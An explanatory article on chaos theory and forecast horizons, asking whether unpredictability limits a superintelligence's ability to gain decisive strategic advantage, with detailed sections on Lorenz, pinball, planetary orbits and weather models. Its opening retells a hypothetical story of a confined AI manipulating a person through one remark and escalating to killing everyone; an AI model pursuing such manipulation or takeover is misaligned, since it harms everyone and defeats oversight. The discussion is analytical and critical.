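# Chaos, computational irreducibility and the limits of long-range strategic planning

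## What is the argument that unpredictability limits any planner?

Long-range strategic planning depends on prediction, and researchers in several fields have found limits to how far ahead anyone can predict. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially until the forecast is useless. Some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can compute their outcome with less work than it takes to run them. People also change their behaviour when they hear predictions about themselves, an effect that social scientists call reflexivity. These limits have long concerned weather services, central banks and military planners. Some writers think they would also limit the power of a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than any human at almost all intellectual tasks.

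A kind of story often told in that debate begins with an AI system confined to a computer, which makes one remark to a person. The remark slightly changes the tone of voice he uses with the next person he meets. This starts a chain of events that no human could have traced in advance, ending with microscopic factories that give the system the means to kill everyone. In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson retell the story in order to reject it. They admit that they relied on oral tradition because they never found an example in print, and that few people rest their case on it. The story is still a useful place to start because its plan is purely open-loop, meaning that the planner fixes its actions in advance and does not revise them as events unfold, so the system has to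 predict everything that follows its remark correctly.

### The premises

The general argument against such stories runs as follows.

1. Some systems have a finite forecast horizon for every possible forecaster. Past a certain lead time, no intelligence can foresee what they will do.
2. Economies and politics are systems of this kind.
3. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others, a planner must foresee economic and political events past that horizon.
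4. Therefore intelligence alone cannot confer a decisive strategic advantage.

The word "alone" matters because the argument does not cover a system that also has an army or a ten-year lead in weapons. Such a system might dominate its rivals without foreseeing much.

Each premise needs a different kind of evidence. Physicists and mathematicians can show that a given system has a horizon. Evidence on whether economies and politics have one, and how long it is, comes largely from the record of people who have tried to forecast them. The premise about what domination requires is a claim about strategy, and writers sometimes treat it as obvious. The Conversation's *Will AI take over?* states that a supreme and unstoppable intelligence would, by definition, have to predict the future accurately. But defining "unstoppable" to include accurate prediction leaves open whether an actor without it could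 still defeat everyone else.

The argument also presupposes some way of telling when a forecast has stopped working. Take a couple who are planning an outdoor wedding. If the wedding is tomorrow, the weather forecast is well worth reading. If it is in six weeks, they do as well by looking up the usual weather for that date. The historical average is their baseline, a simple forecast that a better method has to beat, and the skill of a forecast is how much more accurate it is than the baseline. One common way to put a number on it is

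skill = 1 − (average error of the forecast ÷ average error of the baseline).

Suppose the forecast for tomorrow's temperature is typically wrong by one degree and the historical average by four. The skill is then 0.75. The further off the wedding is, the closer the forecast's error gets to four degrees and the skill to zero. The forecast horizon is the lead time beyond which no skill remains. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, put it at about ten days for detailed weather simulations, after which the simulations do worse than historical averages for the same place. Past the horizon, the couple still know that June is warmer than January, but the forecast adds nothing to that.

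### Determined and predictable

The first premise conflicts with an old intuition that if the world obeys strict laws, a mind that applied them well enough could work out what comes next. The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace gave this idea its classic form in an essay that grew out of a 1795 lecture. *Essay on probabilities* imagines an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every being at one instant, and is vast enough to analyse all of it. Later writers named this intelligence Laplace's demon. It would see the future as plainly as the past. In modern terms, the demon knows the state of the universe, meaning its complete description at one moment. The state from which a forecast starts is called the initial condition.

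Laplace drew his confidence from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comet of 1682 was the same one seen in 1531 and 1607, and had predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the start of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and Laplace counted the comet's return as a confirmation. He extended this certainty to a single molecule of air, writing that its path is as certain as a planet's orbit and that the only difference lies in our ignorance. On Harré's reading in *Pierre Simon de Laplace (1749-1827)*, only ignorance of initial conditions kept Laplace from complete knowledge of the world.

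The step from comets to air molecules treats determinism and predictability as the same property, but philosophers now distinguish them. An event is determined if an earlier state of the world and the laws of nature together fix it, and predictable if some forecaster can work it out beforehand. Weinert (2016), in *Laplace's Demon*, distinguishes causal from predictive determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* goes further and calls determinism and predictability "simply not logically connected" where humans or other finite agents do the predicting.

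Its example is a frictionless billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle. Newton's laws and the opening shot determine the ball's whole path. But each bounce off the curved surface magnifies any small difference in direction, so after several bounces two almost identical shots follow quite different paths. Someone who knows the opening shot only approximately therefore cannot predict where the ball will be, even though its path was determined from the start. Prediction is also possible without determinism. Physicists cannot predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, and on most readings of quantum mechanics nothing determines the moment, but they can predict very well how much of a large lump will be left in a year.

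Heninger and Johnson answer Laplace with a similar argument. In a chaotic system, they argue, approximate knowledge of the present gives approximate knowledge of the future only for a short time, and a forecaster inside the universe can get only approximate knowledge. Laplace's demon, by contrast, had no measurement error and did not have to run its calculations on a computer made of the same matter it was trying to predict. Heninger and Johnson leave open whether exact knowledge of the present would yield exact knowledge of the future.

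The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that it is far from self-evident that nature contains genuinely chaotic systems, except in an approximate sense. But approximate chaos may still be enough to limit a planner, because errors ruin a forecast once they are as large as the quantity the planner wanted to know, even if they then stop growing.

### Four sources of unpredictability

People call a thing unpredictable for at least four reasons, and each would need a different remedy.

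Heninger and Johnson base their argument on the growth of small errors. These errors come from instruments of finite precision, rounding in the calculation, outside influences that the model leaves out and, at the smallest scale, heat and quantum effects. Eliminating them would require perfect knowledge of the system's state, perfect laws and perfect arithmetic, and Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out the first of these. Greater precision short of perfection extends the forecast only a little. If errors in a system grow tenfold every three days, an instrument ten times as precise adds three days to the forecast, and one a thousand times as precise adds only nine. Heninger (2023) calculates that in a pinball machine, an error the size of an atom takes twelve bounces to grow as large as the disks that the ball strikes. Some people who expect a great deal from AI accept this limit.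 Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI will transform medicine and much else, but he also acknowledges that even an incredibly powerful system could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead than today's humans and computers can.

Even someone who knew the initial condition exactly would still have to compute the forecast, and a forecast that takes longer to compute than the event takes to arrive is useless. Faster machines or a clever shortcut can sometimes solve this problem, but a computationally irreducible process has no shortcut. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) describes physicists who are looking for ordinary physical systems that put hard limits on prediction even in principle. For most practical problems, however, the limit depends on how much computing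 power is available. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies to critics who argue that AI must stay weak because many algorithms require so much computation. Gwern argues that these critics overlook an AI system's ability to acquire more resources and the disproportionate gain that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

Only systems containing people or other agents react to predictions. If a respected analyst forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, or a regulator who hears the forecast first may rescue the bank and make the analyst wrong. A forecaster could avoid this problem by keeping the prediction secret, or by working out the reaction and including it in the forecast. Secrecy is hard for planners because they act on their predictions and others can see what they do. AI Impacts suggests that markets are better modelled as "anti-inductive"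 than as chaotic, because traders look for patterns and change them by responding to them. Weinert reports a related argument by the philosopher Karl Popper against directed economies: contingencies force planners to draw up new plans, which interfere with the old ones, so the old plans lose their value as predictions.

Missing data is the most ordinary of the four limits, and the one that intelligence can do most about. Amodei's example is particle physics, where ingenious people have produced many theories but lack the measurements to choose between them. He thinks superintelligence would not help them much, except to build a bigger accelerator sooner. That exception matters because a planner with time can collect more data, and Amodei expects intelligence to overcome many such obstacles in the long run. But some data cannot be recovered, such as what two ministers said in a corridor forty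 years ago.

People can easily mistake one source of unpredictability for another. Earthquakes are notoriously hard to predict, partly because nobody can easily measure what goes on inside a fault, and better instruments might help. The slow churning of the Earth's mantle that drives them may well be chaotic, but AI Impacts estimates that small errors about the mantle would take at least 100,000 years to grow appreciably, so chaos there is no obstacle on a human timescale. The same confusion can arise over economies and politics. A poor forecasting record would show that human forecasters reached a horizon with the data and methods they had. It would not by itself show that every intelligence must stop at the same horizon, and the first two premises together need that stronger claim.

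### What Heninger and Johnson claim

Heninger and Johnson argue in terms of headroom, the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance physically possible. Headroom can be small because people already do the task almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because the task is too hard for any intelligence to do well, as with pinball after a few bounces. Chess is in neither group, because the best programs have beaten the best humans since 1997. Heninger and Johnson consider a superintelligence with as much computing power and memory as one likes, limited only by the laws of physics, so that any limit on it would also apply to weaker systems.

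They claim that chaos theory proves a low limit on how accurate some predictions can be, and that extra intelligence therefore brings diminishing returns in a chaotic system. They apply this more tentatively to people. Chaotic activity in neurons can amplify small uncertainties in less than a second, and they think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. This is a problem for the story of the single remark, because every step in it depends on somebody's brain. They do not claim that human behaviour as a whole is unpredictable, and AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) calls that claim clearly false, since people can predict some of what others will do long in advance.

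Heninger and Johnson also do not claim that intelligence is useless against chaos. A forecaster who cannot predict what a chaotic system will do on a given day can often still predict its averages, though these sometimes shift unpredictably too. A superintelligence might predict them better than people can. Heninger and Johnson say many tasks still have ample room for improvement, and they attach three cautions to their argument. Chaos is hard to prove in systems with many variables, including most systems people care about. Engineers can sometimes design chaos out of a system, and it is sometimes possible to control which pattern of chaotic motion occurs. They also think Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman are probably wrong to argue that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

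So they support the first premise firmly and the second only in part, and they do not assert the conclusion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closer to asserting it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they reject the view of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. A passage that a reader quotes on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting or persuasion. If that were right, there would be little headroom above trained humans in two skills that matter a great deal in politics. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, lists both predictions among those that events have falsified or soon will.

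The most criticized step in the argument is the one from poor prediction to limited power. A commenter on Heninger's *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that a calculation about a ball in a machine with no player shows nothing about how well anyone could play. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument in its simplest form, if applied to humans, would show that they cannot plan and achieve things either, which they plainly do. A defender can answer that humans have already found most of the world's regularities, leaving little for a smarter planner to exploit. That is a substantial claim, and chaos theory by itself does not establish it.

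The main reply to the whole argument is that a planner can steer without forecasting. It can act, observe the result and correct its course, which engineers call feedback control. It can also keep to situations whose outcomes it can predict. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* gave the example of an expert pinball player, who tries to keep the ball out of the more chaotic regions of the table.

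## How does chaos set a limit to prediction?

Whether a planner can safely steer without forecasting depends partly on how soon its forecasts would fail. Mathematicians can calculate how soon forecasts of a chaotic system fail, using a method that grew out of an accidental discovery by the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz in about 1961.

### Lorenz's discovery

Lorenz was running a simplified model of the weather on an early computer. To see part of a run again, he restarted the program from the middle, typing in numbers from the run's printout. The computer held each number to six decimal places, but the printout showed only three. The new run matched the old one for a while, then drifted away until the two had nothing in common. The blog post *The coyote who found chaos* (michalbrennek, 2026) quotes Lorenz's later recollection that he "became rather excited" when a second restart gave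 the same result.

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, showed the effect in a much simpler model, a layer of fluid with a warm bottom and a cool top, like soup in a pan. Warm fluid rises, cool fluid sinks, and the layer starts to turn over in rolls. Three numbers describe its state. X is the strength of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking currents, and Z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady fall between bottom and top. They change according to three equations:

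dX/dt = σ(Y − X)

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

σ and b are constants that depend on the fluid and the shape of the rolls, and r is the strength of the heating. With Lorenz's values for σ and b, steady circulation becomes unstable once r passes about 24.7, and he set r to 28. For about 1,600 time steps the circulation swung back and forth regularly, each swing slightly larger than the last. It then began to reverse direction at irregular intervals, sometimes after one swing and sometimes after two or more, even though nothing in the equations is random.

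Lorenz also gave a general argument. A system that stays within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences stayed small, it would then repeat its past almost exactly. So in a bounded system that never settles into repetition, small differences must grow. He concluded that if the atmosphere is such a system, no method can predict its distant future without exact knowledge of its present. He did not claim to know that it is, since nobody can observe the atmosphere forever, and he left open whether the limit was "a few days or a few centuries". Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* points out that the word "chaos" does not appear in his paper.

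### The horizon formula

To show how the errors grow, Lorenz reduced his model to a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. The rule doubles each number and, if the original was above a half, subtracts the result from two. Suppose the true starting value is 0.300 and a forecaster measures it as 0.301. After one step the two values are 0.600 and 0.602, and after two they are 0.800 and 0.796. After seven steps they are 0.400 and 0.528. The error has doubled at every step, from 0.001 to 0.128, which makes the forecast nearly worthless.

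Most systems do not double their errors so neatly, but in a chaotic system a small error δ still grows on average to about

δ × e^(λt)

after a time t. The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which small errors grow. In the doubling rule it is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. If λ is negative, small errors die away. If it is positive and the system stays within bounds, the system is chaotic. Scientists often give the inverse, 1/λ, which they call the Lyapunov time. It is the time in which an error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

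Now let Δ be the error that makes a forecast useless. A natural choice is the typical difference between two states of the system picked at random, because a forecast that far off is no better than the baseline. The forecast horizon T is the time at which the error reaches Δ. Setting δ × e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives

T ≈ (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ).

Greater precision extends a forecast so little because the horizon depends on the logarithm of δ. Dividing δ by ten adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3 Lyapunov times, to the horizon, however good the measurements already were. Better instruments and analysis reduce δ but don't change λ, which is a property of the system.

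The formula assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, which Lorenz argued in 1969 is untrue of the atmosphere.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger's pinball calculation, which the previous section mentioned, is a good case for the formula because anyone can check it with school geometry. Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them, and a ball bounces among them. Suppose the forecaster's estimate of the ball's path is off to one side by a small distance δ. The ball then hits the curved surface at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. The angle of the surface at the point of impact differs by at least δ/R. A ball rebounds at the angle at which it arrives, so the error in its direction is twice that, 2δ/R. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is off to one side by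 at least

L × 2δ/R = (2L/R) × δ = 5δ.

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. The forecast fails when the error reaches about 2 cm, the radius of a disk, because the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

| Initial error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
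| 0.1 nanometres (about one atom) | 11.9 |

Each tenfold gain in precision adds ln(10)/ln(5), or about 1.4, bounces to the forecast. A ten-million-fold improvement, from a millimetre to the width of an atom, adds ten. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might beat humans at forecasting the ball after eight bounces, by designing sharper cameras or machining the board more precisely. That forecast requires an initial error of no more than about 50 nanometres.

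Heninger takes the width of an atom as the smallest possible δ, citing quantum mechanics. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that the more precisely an object's position is fixed, the less precisely its momentum can be. But for something as heavy as a pinball, this limit is far smaller than an atom. For an 80-gram ball that takes a twentieth of a second to cross the gap, a rough calculation puts the smallest achievable error at around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would give a horizon of about 22 bounces. The atom-sized limit makes more sense as a practical limit, since the ball and the disks consist of atoms that vibrate with heat. The correction has a modest effect, because making δ ten million times smaller less than doubles the horizon.

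No instrument, however good, can reduce the error below the quantum limit. Heninger says that treating the ball quantum-mechanically from the start would give only probabilities. The wave that describes the ball spreads out at the same rate as the classical error, until there is some chance of finding the ball almost anywhere on the board. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) applies similar reasoning to a gas of colliding balls and calculates how many collisions it takes for quantum uncertainty to determine which ball hits which. Its formula multiplies the error by 1 + 2L/R at each collision, because it also counts the sideways error that the ball already had. With Heninger's lengths the factor is six, which would shorten his twelve bounces to about eleven.

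Most of Heninger's simplifications make forecasting easier. His board is flat and frictionless, the disks are perfect circles, and the forecaster knows the ball's velocity exactly. A real machine has a slope, worn rubber and bumpers that kick the ball, so forecasts of it would fail sooner. But he also assumes that nobody touches the ball or looks at it again after launch, which makes forecasting harder. A forecaster who used a camera to measure the ball's position after every bounce would reset the error each time, and could always forecast the next few bounces. The twelve-bounce limit therefore applies to a forecast made once, at the start.

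### What remains predictable

Chaos limits how far ahead a system's exact state can be forecast, but other facts about the system can stay predictable for much longer. Under the doubling rule, a measurement to three decimal places isn't enough to predict the hundredth number. Yet for almost every starting value, the numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the long run, so about half of them are above 0.5 and their average is 0.5. Lorenz noted that turbulent fluids often have irregular details but regular statistics. His three-equation model also stays within a limited region. Wherever it starts, it soon settles onto a thin set of surfaces, so a forecaster can rule out all other states.

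Conservation laws also rule out some possibilities. Heninger's ball changes direction unpredictably but keeps the same speed. The orbits of the inner planets can wander chaotically, but *The Long-Term Dynamical Evolution of Planetary Systems* (2013) notes that the planets' total energy and angular momentum would still limit where they can go.

Forecasters can also get probabilities by running a model many times from slightly different starting states, which is called an ensemble. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) describes an ensemble of 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years, which Laskar ran with Mickaël Gastineau. Each simulation began from a starting state consistent with what astronomers know. Small errors make any single run unreliable as a forecast long before it ends, but the runs together show how often each outcome occurs. In about 99% of them the planets' orbits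 stayed much as they are now, and in about 1% Mercury's orbit became so stretched that it could collide with Venus or fall into the Sun.

An ensemble allows for errors in the starting state but not for errors in the physical laws. When Laskar left out general relativity, which turns Mercury's orbit by an extra 0.43 arcseconds a year, the chance of a collision rose from about 1% to 60%. A smarter forecaster could therefore improve its forecast a great deal by finding a better model, even though it could not say which of the 2,501 simulated futures will happen.

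Finally, λ is an average, and errors grow much more slowly in some states than in others. During the first 1,600 steps of Lorenz's run, the next swing was easy to predict. Heninger says that expert pinball players stay in predictable states by catching the ball on a flipper and sending it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. He guesses that designers made some ramps release extra balls to bring back the chaos, because the game was dull without it. A planner can sometimes also control a chaotic system with small pushes, since their effects grow just as errors do.

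### Chaos in the Solar System

The planets are the best-established case of chaos outside the laboratory, partly because astronomers know the laws of their motion well. Laskar's *A numerical experiment on the chaotic behaviour of the Solar System* (1989) reported a Lyapunov exponent of about one-fifth per million years, or a Lyapunov time of five million years. Computers at the time could not follow the planets around every orbit for long enough, so he used equations with 153,824 terms for the slow change in the shape of the orbits and advanced them in steps of 500 years. Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom later followed the planets directly for 100 million years and found the same value. *Lyapunov exponents in fundamental models of nonlinear resonance* (2024) gives a range of five to seven million years from many such experiments.

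An error in Earth's position grows roughly tenfold every ten million years. Laskar calculates that an error of 15 metres becomes 150 metres after ten million years and 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. Reducing the initial error to 1.5 centimetres would extend the prediction by only about 30 million years.

The solar system, Laplace's favourite example of a predictable system, is chaotic, but its prediction horizon, like that of the Earth's mantle, is too distant to affect any human plan. Its Lyapunov exponent can also be hard to estimate. *Surfing on the Edge* (2007) reports that estimates of the Lyapunov time for the giant planets alone ranged from 7 to 20 million years and depended on the simulation's time step.

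### Animal populations

Ecologists have no equations as reliable as Newton's, so they have to look for chaos in animal counts, which are short and full of errors. *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems* (Rogers, Johnson and Munch, 2022) first tested six detection methods on artificial data for which the right answer was known, and rejected three. One of the rejected methods estimated the Lyapunov exponent directly, by measuring how fast similar stretches of the data moved apart. It wrongly found chaos in 66% of the series that had none, because random disturbances also push similar stretches apart and the method did not separate their effect from chaos.

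The most reliable method predicted each count from several earlier ones and used the fitted model to estimate how errors would grow. It wrongly detected chaos in only 4% of the artificial series without it, but missed 29% of the series with chaos. It classified 34% of 172 real populations as chaotic. The share was 81% for phytoplankton and 16% for mammals.

Earlier surveys had found almost no chaos, including one that found it in only one series out of 634. Rogers and her colleagues mostly blame the models, many of which predicted a population from its last count alone and so ignored its predators and prey. When they imposed the same restriction on their own method, the share of series classed as chaotic fell to about 10%. The result also depended on the length of the record. When they cut the chaotic series to 30 counts each, 42% no longer qualified as chaotic. Many of the 172 series also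 came from the same few places, so they are not independent cases. When the researchers counted each place once, they found chaos in 12 of 57 places.

Laboratory experiments remove some of these doubts because biologists can shut out the weather and repeat a run. *Intrinsic nonlinear dynamics drive single-species systems* describes experiments on single-celled organisms kept in steady conditions with no other species present. Two of the experiments gave positive Lyapunov exponents, one gave a value near zero, and one gave no reliable estimate. *Differences in initial abundances reveal divergent dynamic structures in Gause's predator–prey experiments* reanalyses classic experiments with one predator and one prey. Many populations that started nearly equal soon diverged. The paper attributes the loss of predictability in even these simple systems to both chaos and chance.

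### Chaos or noise in economic data

Economists took up the search in the 1980s. If a simple chaotic rule drove swings in share prices or national output, someone who found the rule could forecast them a short way ahead. William Brock, Davis Dechert and José Scheinkman set out the best-known test in a 1987 working paper, *A Test for Independence Based on the Correlation Dimension*. Suppose two days picked at random have a 30% chance of similar price changes. If each day's change is independent of the day before, two pairs of consecutive days picked at random should match on both days 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. If they match much more often, the series contains some kind of pattern.

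Share prices contain patterns, but these need not come from chaos. Calm days tend to follow calm days, and turbulent days tend to follow turbulent ones, which economists call volatility clustering. This alone produces too many matches, even if nobody could guess whether tomorrow's price will rise or fall. David Hsieh, in *Chaos and Nonlinear Dynamics* (1991), concluded that changing volatility explained the patterns in stock returns better than chaos did. Mototsugu Shintani and Oliver Linton, in *Is There Chaos in the World Economy?* (2003), estimated Lyapunov exponents for the output of several countries and in many cases rejected a positive value. They warned that short records and high noise could have affected the result.

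These problems are hard to avoid in social data. Fifty years of quarterly figures give only 200 points, and laws, technologies and habits change in that time, so the early points may follow different rules from the late ones. Nobody can restart an economy from nearly the same state to see whether it takes a different path. Chaos that involves many variables can also look exactly like chance. The random numbers in a computer game usually come from a fixed rule, but a player who sees only the numbers would think they came from chance. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, add that a system can be unpredictable without chaos, because interactions among its parts sometimes amplify a disturbance and sometimes damp it.

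The tests therefore neither show that economies are chaotic nor rule it out. Anyone who claims that economies have a short forecast horizon needs other evidence, such as the record of actual forecasts. If simple chaos were what limited forecasts, better measurement would extend the forecast horizon by the fixed amounts that the formula gives. It would do little against shocks from outside the economy, such as a drought or an invention, which a planner would have to foresee directly.

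## How far ahead can the weather be predicted?

Meteorologists have a far better record of forecasts than economists do. Weather services issue forecasts every day and can soon check them against what happened. They also know the physical laws that govern the atmosphere. Weather is therefore the best case for measuring a forecast horizon.

A common test of weather forecasts uses a map of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level. This height is around 5.5 kilometres, and its dips and bulges show the large weather systems that steer storms. The score is the correlation between the forecast and observed departures from the normal height. A perfect forecast scores 1 and a worthless one about 0. By convention, a forecast stops being useful when its score falls below 0.6, which happens some time before the forecast horizon.

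### Errors that spread from small to large

If errors of every size grew at the same rate, as the horizon formula assumes, there would be no absolute limit, and enough precision would make next year's weather predictable. Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere does have a limit. Air moves in patterns of many sizes, and the small ones change faster. A gust lasts for seconds, a thunderstorm for an hour or so, and a large storm system for days. If a forecaster gets the gusts inside a thundercloud wrong, the forecast of the cloud soon goes wrong too, and then so does the forecast of the storm system around it.

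An example with invented numbers shows why this gives a finite limit. Suppose errors take four days to spread from patterns 500 kilometres across to patterns 1,000 kilometres across. Suppose also that each step between smaller sizes takes 63% as long as the step above it, which is the ratio for a halving of size in a standard theory of turbulence. A weather service that misses every pattern of 500 kilometres or less can forecast the 1,000-kilometre patterns for four days. If it misses only those of 250 kilometres or less, it gains 2.5 days, and the next halving gains 1.6. However many times it halves the size, the total never exceeds

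4 + 2.5 + 1.6 + 1.0 + 0.6 + … ≈ 10.8 days.

A weather service that observed every gust on Earth could still forecast less than eleven days ahead. The sum is finite only because the steps get shorter. If each step took four days, the total would grow without limit, as it does in the horizon formula. Whether weather prediction has an absolute limit therefore depends on whether small errors in the real atmosphere grow as fast, and spread to larger scales as reliably, as Lorenz supposed.

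Popular accounts use "butterfly effect" for any case where a small cause has large consequences. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for the stronger effect that Lorenz described in 1969, in which smaller initial errors grow faster. Lorenz's three-equation model of 1963 is chaotic but lacks this effect, because it has no small scales.

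### Where the two-week figure comes from

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the estimate that weather is predictable for about two weeks to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, though many people credit Lorenz. Charney's group found that errors in an early computer model of the global atmosphere doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. If the doubling time were constant, measurements ten times as precise would have added nearly 17 days to the forecast range, so the two-week estimate depended on the quality of the observations as well as on the atmosphere.

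The 1966 report was also less definite than its reputation suggests. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, the report estimated that the Northern Hemisphere's weather would lose all predictability after 26 days for one kind of starting error. The same article quotes a later comment that "there is no reason that it is a fixed number", since the limit should vary with region, season and altitude. Lorenz's 1969 calculation does not settle the number either. Vonich and Hakim cite recent critics who point out that his model left out friction and the temperature contrasts that feed large storms, a weakness Lorenz later acknowledged.

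Fuqing Zhang and colleagues made the best-known modern estimate in 2019 by running two very detailed global models from almost identical starting states and measuring how fast the runs separated. According to Penn State's *Predictability limit*, reliable forecasts of daily weather in the mid-latitudes reached nine to ten days, and new technology could add another four or five over the coming decades. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020), a response to Žagar and Szunyogh, who had questioned the method, explains that the extra days assume a nearly perfect model and starting errors a tenth of their present size. If a tenfold gain in precision adds only five days, errors must double about every day and a half, much faster than in the 1966 model. Any estimate of this kind takes the growth of errors from a model, so its accuracy depends on how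 well the model simulates small-scale weather.

Weather services have approached this limit slowly, extending the range of useful forecasts by roughly one day per decade since about 1980 through better satellites, models and ways of combining observations. At that pace, gaining another four or five days would take 40 to 50 years.

The two-week figure applies to large weather systems. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) gives a much shorter range for rain and for the strength of tropical cyclones. The table combines Kieu's figures with others that Vonich and Hakim collected.

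| What the forecast is about | Estimated limit |
|---|---|
| Rain from thunderstorms and clusters of storms | 1–2 days |
| Strength of a tropical cyclone after its peak | 1–3 days |
| Mid-latitude weather, with starting errors a tenth of today's | about 15 days |
| Weather in a detailed simulation, forecast with the same model | 17 days in the mid-latitudes, over 20 in the tropics |
| Average of many forecasts from slightly different starts | about 23 days |

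The average lasts longest because it smooths out the details on which the individual forecasts disagree.

### AI weather models

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves the equations of motion in small time steps. AI models such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather don't solve these equations. Their developers trained them on about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining old observations with a physics-based model. Each AI model takes in the state of the atmosphere and outputs the state a few hours later, typically 6 or 24. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own output as the next input.

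So far, AI has sped up weather forecasting far more than it has extended its range. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, report that AI models are 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones and now rival them up to about two weeks ahead, or about a month when judged on the quality of their probabilities. But AI models still depend on physics-based models for their training data and usually for their starting states, and they can do worse on record-breaking extremes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues measured a useful range of 9.3 days for Pangu-Weather, close to the nine or ten days that Zhang's team gave for physics-based forecasts.

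These models have nevertheless overturned one supposed limit. According to a 1994 estimate, forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. The estimate was for a forecaster who searches the records for a day almost identical to today and predicts that the same weather will follow. Neural networks need only decades of data, partly because they fit a general rule instead of looking for a match. The estimate applied only to the matching method, but people had taken it as a reason to doubt every method that relied on data.

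### A thirty-day fit in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim asked whether GraphCast could follow the real weather for longer if it started from a slightly different state. They ran it from the ERA5 state for a date in 2020 and compared the result with what happened. They calculated how to change each number in the starting state to reduce the error, made small changes in that direction, and repeated this hundreds of times. They fitted the first two days of weather, then the first five, then the first eight, and so on.

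Vonich and Hakim did this for 732 start times, two on each day of the year, and fitted 14 days of weather each time. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average and by 77% in the worst case. For 61 of the start times, they used more precise arithmetic and fitted 32 days. After 15 days, these runs were about as accurate as ordinary GraphCast forecasts after five. Their score stayed above 0.6 until day 27.5, and Vonich and Hakim could still detect some skill at day 33.

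None of these runs was a forecast, because the method calculates each correction from the weather of the following weeks. The runs show that better starting states existed, but the method can't find one for a new forecast. Forecasters could use a correction that worked on every date, because they could calculate it from past years. Vonich and Hakim tried adding the average of their 732 corrections to every starting state, but the error fell by only 1–2%. Nearly all the gain came from corrections that suited a single date, and the researchers do not yet know how to find these in advance.

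The result could still bear on the absolute limit, because if unobserved gusts and clouds must ruin any forecast of large weather systems within two weeks, no starting state should keep a model on track for a month. The corrections were about as small as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, so the observations do not clearly rule out the corrected states. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors affect large systems only weakly, and that these systems are predictable for at least 30 days. Their claim covers only large systems because the version of GraphCast they used has a grid too coarse for smaller ones.

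The corrections may have compensated for GraphCast's own faults. The starting state contains about 10.8 million adjustable numbers, and in a chaotic system small adjustments have large effects later. But that is only about 1.6% of the number of values in the 32 days of weather that the runs had to match. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, which should have improved about as much as GraphCast if the corrections had simply brought the starting state closer to the truth. At day four its error fell by 21%, against 62% for GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. The test slightly disadvantages Pangu-Weather, which could not use all of the corrections because it starts from one snapshot of the atmosphere and GraphCast starts from two.

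Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, then adjusted GraphCast itself instead of the starting state, again in hindsight. Over 36 dates, this reduced the error of the ten-day forecasts by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting state. Adjusting both reduced it by 80%, so either correction can largely replace the other. A good fit in hindsight is therefore not enough to determine whether the error came from the data or the model.

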